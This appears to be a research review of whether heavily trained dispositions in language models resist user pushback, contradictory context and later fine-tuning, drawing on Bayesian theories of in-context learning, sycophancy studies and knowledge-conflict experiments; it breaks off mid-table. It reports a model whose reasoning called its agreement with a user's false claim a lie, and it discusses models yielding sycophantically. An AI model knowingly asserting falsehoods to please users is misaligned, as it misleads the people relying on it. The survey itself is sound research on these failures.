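# Does training a behavior more often make a language model hold to it under pushback?

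## The question, and what is meant by training frequency and resistance

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text by adjusting its numerical weights over many examples. Further training turns it into an assistant. During training it acquires dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way across many prompts, such as stating that Paris is the capital of France, declining to help with a burglary, or keeping a polite tone. Some dispositions are trained on many thousands of examples and others on very few. The question is whether the more heavily trained ones are more resistant to change when a user disputes them, when the prompt contains material that favors a different response, and when developers later train the model on something else. No study appears to have varied only the amount of training and then measured resistance in conversation, so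 most of the evidence is indirect.

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the training data. Suppose a user keeps insisting to Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, that the capital of France is Lyon. The right answer appears on an enormous number of web pages. Suppose the user then insists that some other company built Olmo. The model has had far less training on who built it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 290 prompts about the model's identity among the 2,268,468 examples of one training stage, compared with 89,642 prompts on safety. A natural guess is that the model would hold to its answer about the capital of France but give in about who built it.

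The guess may be right, but training on frequent statements of a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will keep to it under pushback. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a second model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that stoplights detect cars by sensing metal. It still held this at turn 9, but at turn 12 it agreed with the user that the sensors weigh cars. Its reasoning at that turn identified the agreement as a lie, so the fact was still available to the model. Stating a fact and keeping to it against objections may be separate dispositions, and ordinary text probably trains the first far more than the second.

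In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity through questions hidden in stories, pictures and unrelated tasks. The share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. But Krishna and Jain did not know how many identity examples each model had trained on, and asking indirectly does not test how a model responds to objections, so the range is weak evidence about how training frequency affects resistance.

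### How training exercises a disposition

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion tokens across all the stages that turn it into an assistant. A page about France gives the model practice at recalling that Paris is the capital. A story about an AI system that lets engineers switch it off may also give the model practice at behaving that way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by pretraining models from scratch with about 1% of the tokens coming from generated documents about well-behaved AI systems. When asked to choose between two actions, the resulting model picked the misaligned one 9% of the time, compared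 with 45% for a model trained without those documents. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a related method that trains an existing model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the assistant's side of example conversations. Each example trains the behaviors shown in its response once per pass through the data. The smallest OLMo 2 model made two passes through 861,812 such examples, according to *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026).

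Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model. A pair therefore trains a disposition mainly when the two responses differ in it. If both decline a request, the model learns little about declining from the pair. Ettinger and colleagues had a similar problem when they drew both responses from strong models and saw no gain. They suspected that the responses were too similar, and got better results after deliberately choosing poorer responses as the worse half of each pair.

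Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. The model answers a prompt several times, a program or a judge model scores each answer, and training pushes the model toward the answers that score above the group's average. Suppose six of eight answers get a reward of 1 and two get 0. The average is 0.75, so each success gets a push of +0.25 and each failure gets −0.75. If all eight get the same reward, every push is zero, and Ettinger and colleagues discard the group. *WildTrace* (2026), a test of methods for detecting training data, likewise draws its reinforcement-learning examples only from prompts that produced a non-zero push. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't train a disposition that the model already always shows, or one that it never shows.

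### What "how often" can mean

Training frequency, as used here, is the number of training examples that display a disposition. Studies count it in several ways, which can give conflicting results. For example, a hypothetical fine-tuning run presents 200,000 examples in all, including some that display two dispositions, refusing to name drug doses and answering in metric units. Each disposition then gets 500 reinforcement-learning prompts, with eight attempts per prompt.

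| Count | Refusing doses | Metric units |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct examples | 1,000 | 100 |
| Passes over each example | 2 | 20 |
| Total presentations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the fine-tuning run | 1% | 1% |
| Rewarded attempts | 3,900 | 2,400 |
| Attempts in groups with mixed results | 400 | 3,200 |

Which behavior is trained more often depends on the measure. The two have the same number of presentations and the same share, but one has ten times as many distinct examples. The last two rows are for a model that refuses doses on all eight attempts for 450 prompts and on six of eight for the other 50, and that uses metric units on all eight attempts for 100 prompts and on four of eight for the other 400. Refusing doses earns more rewards, but using metric units has eight times as many attempts that can change the weights.

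Real training runs show the same divergence. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) matches an SFT dataset to a reinforcement-learning run in three ways. Matching the number of solvable prompts gives 9,963 examples. Matching the number of correct answers gives 39,623, and adding the 98,641 wrong answers brings the total to 138,264, nearly fourteen times the smallest figure. The largest block of mathematics in Olmo 3's SFT data has 752,997 examples, but Ettinger and colleagues kept up to sixteen solutions per problem. If every problem had sixteen, the block would cover about 47,000 problems.

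A share also doesn't show the size of the training run. One percent of Tice and colleagues' 500 billion pretraining tokens is 5 billion tokens, while one percent of the tokens in Olmo 3's later stages is 450 million. Examples of the opposite disposition matter too. Before training their 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues removed responses in which the assistant gave an identity other than Olmo, a change that would be left out if we counted only the 290 identity prompts.

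### Three kinds of resistance

Pushback is a user turn that disputes the model's answer or conduct, with or without new evidence. Researchers usually measure resistance by the collapse rate, which is the share of conversations in which the model abandons its position within a given number of turns. Studies differ in what they count as pushback. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, ran debates in which the user said "I do not agree with your argument" four times without giving reasons, and recorded the turn at which the model first abandoned its stance. They assigned that stance in the prompt, so the debates test how well a model keeps to an instruction more than how well it keeps to something it learned in training. Tang and colleagues required their simulated user to bring a new argument every turn, and counted a collapse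 only when the model asserted the false claim in its own voice. *Jagged Judges* (2026) treats a single push and ten turns of sustained pressure as separate tests.

Models can yield to pushback through sycophancy, which means moving toward a user's view because the user holds it rather than because of evidence. The prompt can also contain contrary material other than a user's opinion, such as a retrieved article, a set of example dialogues or a competing answer shown next to the model's own. When such text changes the model's behavior without changing its weights, researchers call this in-context learning.

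Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, compared the two situations. They collected multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed, then gave one model the other's full argument, either as a user's rebuttal in a second turn or side by side with its own answer for it to judge between them. Llama-3.3-70B adopted the rival answer 86.0% of the time as a rebuttal and 56.5% of the time side by side. GPT-4o mini adopted it less often as a rebuttal (37.6%) than side by side (46.1%). So a ranking of models by one kind of resistance may not hold for the other.

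Later fine-tuning differs from pushback in a conversation because it changes the model's weights. A model that gives in during one conversation will start the next from its old position, but after fine-tuning it may no longer have that position. The loss of earlier learned behavior when a network trains on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their documents persisted after identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on the documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model. This is evidence that the effect can last through later training, but the questions were single-turn and nobody argued with the answers, so the study didn't test pushback.

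There is reason to expect a model's resistance to users to differ from its resistance to further training. A disposition could be hard to change by fine-tuning and still disappear when a user objects, because the model has also learned to agree with users. A model might also keep a habit through a long argument but lose it after a short fine-tuning run on data that never mentions it.

### Baseline rates and good arguments

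The baseline rate is how often the model shows the disposition before any pushback. More training will often raise this rate, which can look like greater resistance even if resistance hasn't changed. Suppose one model gives the right answer 95 times in 100 and another 60 times, and each abandons a third of its right answers when challenged. The first keeps about 63 right answers and the second keeps 40, although they are equally resistant.

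Tang and colleagues report separately how often each model failed to state the correct position at the start. Within five turns, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct had failed on 57 of 100 questions with a false premise, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 51. These totals include 37 questions where Olmo had not stated the correct position at the start, and 6 for Gemini. Among the questions each model first got right, Olmo gave way on 20 of 63 (32%) and Gemini on 45 of 94 (48%), which reverses their order. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 63 questions Olmo got right are probably the ones it knew best.

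A model can also appear firm because it performs poorly even before pushback. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained a Llama model only to resist persuasion. When a user asked whether it was sure, its accuracy fell by 0.4 points, compared with 33 for the untrained model. But it started at 43.9%, compared with 73.1% for the untrained model, partly because some training runs produced models that declined to answer. In a cruder case, a pretrained Olmo model kept repeating one reply, and Tang and colleagues' scoring counted this as holding its position.

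A model that has made a mistake should change its answer when someone shows it why. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only training cut the model's accuracy from 61.5% to 13.7% on conversations where the other speaker had the correct answer. *Jagged Judges* therefore separates corrective changes of answer from corrupting ones, and Kim and Khashabi report how often a model yields when it was right and when it was wrong. A model that never yielded would score zero on both measures, but it would also never correct an error. Llama-3.3-70B adopted the full rebuttal in 80.3% of cases where it was right and 91.6% of cases where it was wrong, which suggests that it was only slightly sensitive to whether the objection was sound.

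When the trained behavior is a tone or a format, there may be no correct answer for the model to hold to. A user who asks for shorter answers is usually entitled to them, so complying is not usually a failure. Whether yielding is a fault in these cases depends on whether the developer meant users to be able to change the behavior.

### Four candidate predictors

Training frequency is the simplest candidate explanation for a model's resistance to pushback. In Bayesian accounts of in-context learning, more training examples of a behavior would raise its prior odds, meaning how likely it is relative to an alternative before the conversation begins. A user would then need more contrary text to overturn the behavior.

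Coverage is the variety of situations in which a disposition was trained. A thousand refusals of nearly the same request give high frequency and low coverage. Tice and colleagues generated documents for 2,671 test questions and held back another 1,503, for which they generated none. Documents about well-behaved AI systems also lowered misaligned choices on the held-back questions, from 40% to 6%, so the effect extended beyond the trained scenarios. This result concerns baseline rates, not resistance to pushback. The hypothesis to test is that broader coverage also makes a disposition harder to argue away, because a long dispute moves the conversation into situations that narrow training did not include.

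Pressure examples are training examples in which someone challenges the disposition and the model keeps to it. Not every multi-turn conversation is one. Olmo 3's preference data includes 10,000 multi-turn prompts, but Ettinger and colleagues built them from follow-up requests, related questions and paraphrases, not disputes. If resistance depends on pressure examples, a disposition trained with a few of them could withstand pushback better than one trained with many examples that contain no objections.

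The last candidate is fit with the rest of what the model has learned. A false claim about a well-known city conflicts with thousands of other things in the training data, whereas almost nothing contradicts one about an invented village. Fit might explain an asymmetry in Tice and colleagues' results. They trained models on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems, with nearly the same number per question (2,815 and 2,780) and the same 1% share. The well-behaved documents cut misaligned choices by 36 points, but the badly behaved ones raised them only from 45% to 51%. Another possible explanation is that the ordinary web text already contained plenty of talk about dangerous AI, so adding more had little effect.

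In released models, these predictors tend to increase together. Tang and colleagues found that models resisted stereotypes for longer than false factual premises. They suggested that training coverage was the reason, because harmlessness training penalizes endorsing a stereotype, while no equivalent objective trains a model to defend a fact against a persistent user. Greater coverage could mean more examples of refusing, more varied examples, or more examples in which a user pushed back, and their comparison cannot distinguish among these.

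## What Bayesian theories of in-context learning predict

Bayesian accounts of in-context learning give the main theoretical reason to expect heavily trained dispositions to resist pushback. In these accounts, a language model uses its prompt as evidence about what kind of text it has been given, and predicts the next words accordingly. Training sets the model's probabilities before it receives a prompt, so frequently trained dispositions would start out more probable.

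Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, supposed that every training document has a hidden theme or structure, called a concept. A random process picks the concept, choosing some more often than others, and then generates the document's words from it. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. For example, biographies often give a person's name and then their nationality. If a prompt reads "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model can infer the pattern and continue with "Polish".

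### The central equation

The same reasoning applies to a dispute. Let H be the hypothesis that this is a conversation in which the assistant keeps to its answer, A the hypothesis that it is one in which the assistant adopts the user's answer, and C the text of the conversation so far. Bayes' rule gives

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

and the same formula holds with A in place of H. Dividing one by the other removes P(C), and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

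log( P(H | C) / P(A | C) ) = log( P(H) / P(A) ) + log( P(C | H) / P(C | A) )

The left side is the log posterior odds, which measure how strongly the model favors keeping its answer after reading the conversation. On the right, the log prior odds measure how strongly it favored keeping it before reading, and the log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the conversation fits H than A. Each turn adds one term to this ratio, and the term for an objection is usually negative.

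Training would therefore set the prior odds, and the user's turns would determine the likelihood ratio. In Xie and colleagues' setting, a concept's prior probability is the share of training documents generated from it, so training more often on a concept's documents raises its prior.

Xie and colleagues also proved that, with enough examples in the prompt, the model's predictions match the concept behind those examples. The proof requires each example to distinguish that concept from the alternatives by more than the error introduced by joining unrelated examples together. Under that condition, the prior affects how many examples the model needs, but not its eventual predictions. The theory therefore predicts that a model trained more often on a behavior will take longer to abandon it under pushback, but will still abandon it if the user keeps supplying informative text.

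### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that before any pushback a model keeps to one answer with probability 0.99 and to another with probability 0.90. The odds are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, and their natural logarithms (the log odds) are about 4.6 and 2.2. If each objection lowers the log odds by 0.5, the model reaches even odds after about 9.2 objections on the first answer and 4.4 on the second.

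| Starting probability | Shift per turn | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | Turns to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 9.2 |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 18.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 8.8 |

Multiplying the prior odds by ten adds 2.3 to the log-odds, so the answer lasts 4.6 more turns if each turn subtracts 0.5. Halving the effect of each turn doubles the number of turns the answer lasts. For the answer that starts at 0.99, this adds about 9.2 turns, the same as multiplying its prior odds by a hundred. A fairly small change in the weight of each objection can therefore matter as much as a very large change in the prior.

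### Does the prior follow the training count?

If prior odds rose in proportion to the number of training examples, ten times the training would add those 4.6 turns. This proportionality is an assumption, and it holds in Xie and colleagues' setting because they assume that the model has learned the training distribution exactly. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that their theorem does not cover arbitrary natural-language prompts. A model can also make good Bayesian predictions even if its training was not a Bayesian update of its weights.

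An experiment with equal counts shows that frequency isn't the only influence on the prior. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the two solutions' combined probability. When the errors were random, the correct solution got 59.0%. The difference is only about 0.4 in log-odds, less than the effect of one turn in the worked example, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. Still, because the counts were equal in both conditions, the difference must come from the kind of wrong solution the correct one competed with.

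The prior might also grow with training in a different way. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on artificial tasks such as predicting draws from urns of colored balls. A network could memorize the urns it had seen or learn a general way to estimate the contents of any urn. They modeled the log-odds of memorizing over the general strategy as a term that grows as N^(1−α), where N is the number of training steps, minus a penalty for the greater complexity of memorizing. With three fitted parameters, the probabilities from this formula correlated at 0.98 or more with how close the networks were to each strategy, in all three kinds of task.

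Under this relation, if α is 0.5, ten times the training multiplies the growing term by about 3.2, whereas with proportional prior odds the same increase always adds 2.3 to the log-odds. But Wurgaft and colleagues compared strategies as total training grew, not two dispositions that appeared at different rates in training, so their formula can't simply replace the assumption of proportional odds. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) proposes another model, in which a hypothesis's starting log-odds depend on its complexity, with no term for how often it appeared in training.

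### Fine-tuning doses in toy models

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came closer to a dose-response test. They used the theory to derive a curve for how a model's predictions improve with the number of examples in its prompt. When all the examples come from one source, their formula implies that

log posterior odds = log(ρ⁺ / ρ⁻) + K × n × log(P⁺ / P⁻)

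Here n is the number of examples, and ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the prior probabilities of the matching source and of its rivals. P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the matching source and its rivals would give to an example, and K is a fitted coefficient for how efficiently the model learns from the prompt. This is the central equation again, with K × log(P⁺ / P⁻) as the shift per example. If P⁺ were 0.6, P⁻ 0.2 and K 1, each example would add 1.1 to the log-odds.

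Researchers pretrained small models on documents from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between unseen states and emit a symbol at each step. Each source supplied documents at the same rate, and the fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show how the prior responds to unequal rates. The fitted priors also moved closer to equality when the examples in the prompt were longer, even with the same training data, so they depend on more than training frequency.

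Arora and colleagues then gave the models supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one source only, at seven doses from 1% to 100% of the amount of data in five passes of pretraining. The prior shifted abruptly to that source once the dose passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. The probabilities the models gave to each source's symbols also changed, at about the same dose for every model size.

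If chat models behaved the same way, extra examples of a disposition might have little effect on its prior below the threshold and a large effect near it. The same number of examples might also be enough for a small model but not for a large one. However, the fine-tuning data contained nothing from the other four sources, whereas ordinary training mixes examples of a disposition with much other material. This mixing could change both the threshold and how abrupt the shift is.

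Direct preference optimization (DPO), by contrast, lowered the probabilities that the models gave to symbols from all the sources, including the favored one, so it altered the likelihoods as well as the prior. Each training pair set a sample from the favored source against one from another source. As the dose rose from 0.1% to 10%, all the curves that Arora and colleagues tried fit less well. If DPO also altered the likelihoods in a chat model, the number of preference pairs would be a poor guide to the prior odds.

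Arora and colleagues also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the Instruct version, which was trained further to act as an assistant. In tests of harmful behavior, the Instruct version started with a lower prior, but with enough contrary context its posterior still rose to its ceiling. They took this as evidence that instruction tuning changes the model's prior over tasks and not its knowledge of them. The central equation predicts this pattern if training changes only the prior. But the two versions differ in all the training done after pretraining, so the comparison can't show how much of the shift came from the number of training examples.

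### Belief curves in a released model

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a similar equation mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked the model whether it would say various statements, after a prompt containing up to 128 answers in keeping with a persona. The five main datasets covered personas that the model seldom adopts by default, such as one that believes life has no meaning. Their equation for the log-odds of answering as the persona would is

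log posterior odds = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

where b is the starting log-odds, N is the number of examples in the prompt and γ sets how much they count. The exponent makes the evidence accumulate sublinearly, so that later examples add less than earlier ones. The last term is for activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push its output toward a concept. The strength of the push is m, and a is a fitted coefficient.

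The equation predicts an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve, and the measured probability followed one, changing slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off. In the worked example, the probability of the answer that starts at 0.99 falls by 10 percentage points in the first five turns and 49 in the next five, although every turn moves the log-odds by the same amount. So a model that seems firm for many turns and then suddenly gives way, as DeepSeek V4 Pro did on stoplights, may have been moving steadily toward the user's position from the start.

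Steering shifted the curve left or right, as the theory predicts if steering changes the prior. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing a released model's prior without changing the examples. The predicted number of examples needed to make the persona the more likely answer correlated at 0.97 with the observed number. However, steering is not training, and Bigelow and colleagues estimated b from the model's behavior, not from how often each persona appeared in the training data.

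The equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's behavior at 0.98, on average across the five datasets. Those predictions were for the same personas used in the fit, so they show that the equation can fill in missing parts of a curve, but not that it could predict the curve for a new persona. Bigelow and colleagues also allowed only two alternatives, the persona and everything else, and fitted the equation to averages over many prompts. A single conversation could be much less regular.

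If evidence accumulated sublinearly, a high starting probability would protect an answer more. With α and γ both 0.5, the model in the worked example would need about 84 opposing examples to reach even odds on the answer that starts at 0.99, and 19 on the one that starts at 0.90. With a constant shift it needed 9.2 and 4.4, so the ratio between the two numbers roughly doubles. The weight of each example also matters more, because halving γ now quadruples the number of examples needed instead of doubling it.

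### Other curves fit about as well

A good fit doesn't establish that models are Bayesian. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three other curves, including two power laws from earlier work on long prompts. The table gives each curve's average error. To test extrapolation, they fitted the curves to the first 5% of each series of examples and predicted the rest.

| Curve | Toy models, full fit | Toy models, extrapolation | Released models |
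|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |

The Bayesian curve was clearly best at extrapolation in the toy models. On the seven released models, the logistic curve had a slightly lower error, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it. A Bayesian choice between two hypotheses produces an S-shaped curve, but other mechanisms can too, and they are hard to rule out by fitting curves.

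Some direct evidence also counts against a strictly Bayesian reading. If the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecaster can't expect its own forecast to drift in a particular direction, because it would already have made the correction. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found violations of this condition, called a martingale condition, in language models. The theory may still be a useful approximation, but its fitted "priors" are partly just parameters of a curve.

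### An objection is not a demonstration

The experiments above filled the prompt with demonstrations of the alternative behavior, but a user who asks "are you sure?" doesn't demonstrate any behavior. For a Bayesian reader, the question is evidence that the assistant is wrong only if users ask it more often when the assistant is wrong than when it is right. For example, if users ask it in 60% of conversations where the assistant is wrong and 20% of those where it is right, the question triples the odds that the assistant is wrong, which adds 1.1 to the log-odds.

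Repeating an objection adds less evidence than raising it the first time, because a user who has doubted an answer once is likely to doubt it again whether or not it is right. If the first objection lowers the model's log-odds by 0.5 and each repetition counts half as much as the one before, the total reduction never exceeds 1.0. In the worked example, the answer that starts at 0.90 would then never fall below 0.77. So the theory can predict that a model's answer won't collapse, however many times a user repeats an objection. Hong and colleagues' simulated user repeated one sentence, while Tang and colleagues' user brought a new argument each turn, so a turn in one study doesn't provide the same amount of evidence as a turn in the other.

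Actual models often move much further than this. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had a user name a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. Averaged over four datasets, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of the answers it had first got right, and Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1%. The apparent source of a text also affects how much it moves a model. After a model made a mistake, the researchers gave it a passage supporting the right answer, presented either as a reference note or as the user's view. All four models tested corrected fewer mistakes when the passage was presented as the user's view. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 60.7% to 53.9%.

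*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's reactions with what Bayes' rule prescribes. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city. It then read that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option, and it answered again without seeing its first answer. A Bayesian reasoner would switch only when its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. Gemma switched even when its confidence was much higher than the adviser's accuracy.

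| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Higher initial confidence predicted less switching, as the theory says it should, but Gemma gave opposing advice more weight than the theory allows. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far. Unless its confidence was above 0.77, Gemma usually deferred even to an adviser with 50% accuracy on a two-option question. Disagreement from such an adviser contains no information, because the adviser is guessing.

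The model's own replies also matter because they are part of the conversation, and an account that adds up only the user's turns leaves them out. When given opposing advice, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. In the central equation, an earlier reply that states the answer may count as evidence that this is a conversation in which the assistant keeps to that answer.

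The prediction also depends on which hypotheses the model compares. Web pages about Paris raise the prior odds that Paris is the capital of France, but not necessarily the odds that an assistant will stand by this under pushback. If most objections in the training dialogues are followed by an apology and a correction, an objection is strong evidence that a correction comes next. A model could then follow Bayes' rule closely and still give up a fact that appeared a million times in its training data.

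### A shifted starting point and a changed slope

Training could therefore affect resistance by shifting the starting point, which is the prior odds, or by changing the slope, which is how far the log-odds move with each objection. Economists have long separated these two effects in people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) describes people who update correctly from an unusual prior, and others who react too much or too little to evidence. A simple way to include overreaction and underreaction in the central equation is to multiply the log-likelihood ratio by a number β. Bayes' rule corresponds to a β of 1, a higher value means overreaction, and a lower one underreaction.

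The number of turns before a collapse doesn't show whether a model started with a strong belief or moved slowly under pushback. In the worked example, an answer that starts at 0.99 and moves 0.5 log-odds per turn reaches even odds after almost the same number of turns as one that starts at 0.90 and moves 0.25. Researchers also need the baseline rate and the whole curve. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) addresses this by measuring how far the log-odds move from each model's own starting belief as evidence arrives. The model that moved most, Qwen3 without reasoning, also had the worst Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts, so a steep slope isn't a sign of good judgment.

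For pushback, the relevant slope is the weight a model gives to a user's objection. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari et al., 2025) estimated this by asking models for a probability in three conditions. The prompt gave evidence alone, added a third party's opinion, or presented the same opinion as the user's. The difference between the last two conditions measures how much further a model moves because the opinion is the user's. The paper also computed the probability each model should have reached given its own stated prior and likelihoods. Fine-tuning that rewarded agreement with this probability reduced both sycophancy and inconsistency, which suggests that training can change the slope.

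*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., 2026) gives clearer evidence that training can change how a model updates. It compares two copies of Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned with the same procedure to recommend flights to a user whose preferences they had to infer over five rounds. One copy learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, and the other from the user's true choices. The first matched the ideal recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the second and about a third for the original model. Nobody disputed the model's answers in this task, but training models directly to resist pushback can also change how much they revise their answers, sometimes even when the user offers good evidence.

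Comparing facts within one model can test the theory if objections have about the same weight on every topic. The facts the model was trained on more often should then last longest, which fits the evidence that frequent facts resist contradictory context. This prediction doesn't carry over to comparisons between models, because objections can move one model more than another. A model that starts at a probability of 0.99 and loses 1.0 in natural log-odds per turn reaches even odds after 4.6 turns, while one that starts at 0.90 and loses 0.25 per turn takes 8.8 turns.

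## Facts seen often in pretraining and contradiction in the prompt

Researchers can test whether frequent training protects a fact by contradicting common and rare facts in the prompt and comparing which ones the same model gives up. A contradiction between the prompt and a memorized fact is called a knowledge conflict. For example, the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. The model has kept its memorized answer if it replies "Warsaw" and adopted the in-context answer if it replies "London".

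### Counting facts in the training text

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals to make 62,992 prompts of this kind. They worked mainly with Pythia, a family of models whose training text, the Pile, is public, so they could count how often each name appeared in it. The models kept the memorized capital more often for countries that appeared more often. As model size increased to 2.8 billion parameters, memorized answers became dominant first for the most frequent countries and then for rarer ones.

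The frequency of the false answer also mattered. Models were less likely to adopt a frequently mentioned city such as Beijing than an obscure one such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia, whichever country the prompt asked about. If the prompt asks about Poland, the number of training documents about Poland is the same for either false answer, so it can't explain the difference. A model may be more likely to reject Beijing as Poland's capital because it has learned to connect Beijing with China. The resistance would then come from the model's other knowledge, not from how often it saw the disputed fact.

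Yu and colleagues also changed the outcome without retraining, by rescaling the output of a single attention head, a component that carries information from one part of the text to another. In their most successful case, the model gave the in-context city 88% of the time and the memorized one 4% of the time. The weights that stored the capitals had not changed, so a model can stop using a fact that its weights still store.

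### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

Recording only the final answer misses smaller shifts in probability. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, therefore defined two scores. The persuasion score belongs to a context c, meaning a piece of text placed before a question q about some entity:

persuasion(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) × log( p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) )

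The sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q) is the probability of an answer after that context, and p(a | q) is its average probability over all contexts. The score is zero if the context makes no difference. The susceptibility score belongs to the entity in the question, and is the average persuasion score over all contexts:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

In a hypothetical example, a prompt is equally likely to name Ljubljana or Oz as the capital of a country. For Slovenia, a model gives Ljubljana a probability of 0.9 when the prompt names Ljubljana and 0.7 when it names Oz. For an invented country, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. With natural logarithms and only these two answers, the susceptibility scores are 0.03 for Slovenia and 0.37 for the invented country. The scores measure how much the answer depends on the prompt, whether or not the prompt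 is correct.

Du and colleagues calculated these scores for six Pythia models on 122 kinds of question, such as a place's official language or a person's university. For each kind they used 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, excluding invented names that appeared in the training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities had significantly lower susceptibility scores than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes–no questions. The difference generally grew with model size. The 70-million-parameter model showed no significant difference for any kind of question, perhaps because it was too small to have learned much about the real entities. If so, exposure to a fact in training makes a model less susceptible only to the extent that the model has learned the fact.

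Comparing real entities with invented ones only tests whether some exposure differs from none. To compare different amounts of exposure, Du and colleagues counted how often an entity and its answer appeared within 50 words of each other in the Pile. The rank correlation between this count and susceptibility was −0.23, so frequency accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank. Frequent pairs had mostly low susceptibility scores, while rare pairs had both high and low ones.

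The score is an imperfect measure of resistance to contradiction. Only 6 of the 600 equally weighted contexts named each entity, and the rest made claims about something else, so a low score may partly mean that the model ignored irrelevant sentences. However, the six contexts that named the entity were usually more persuasive, so they influenced the score more than their number suggests. The measurements were also noisy, because Du and colleagues looked only at the next token and searched about a third of the Pile. Such noise usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation could be stronger than −0.23.

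### Newer models give mixed results

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the capitals experiment on 31 models. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers estimated each country's frequency from general web, Wikipedia and news text, and divided the countries into ten equal groups by frequency. They counted a model as supporting the frequency effect if the rank correlation was at least 0.3 and the model kept the memorized answer at least 5 percentage points more often for the most frequent group than for the rarest. Seventeen models met both conditions. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of prompts on which they kept the memorized capital.

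| Model | Rarest tenth | Fifth tenth | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 10.9 | 37.7 | 74.5 | 0.63 |
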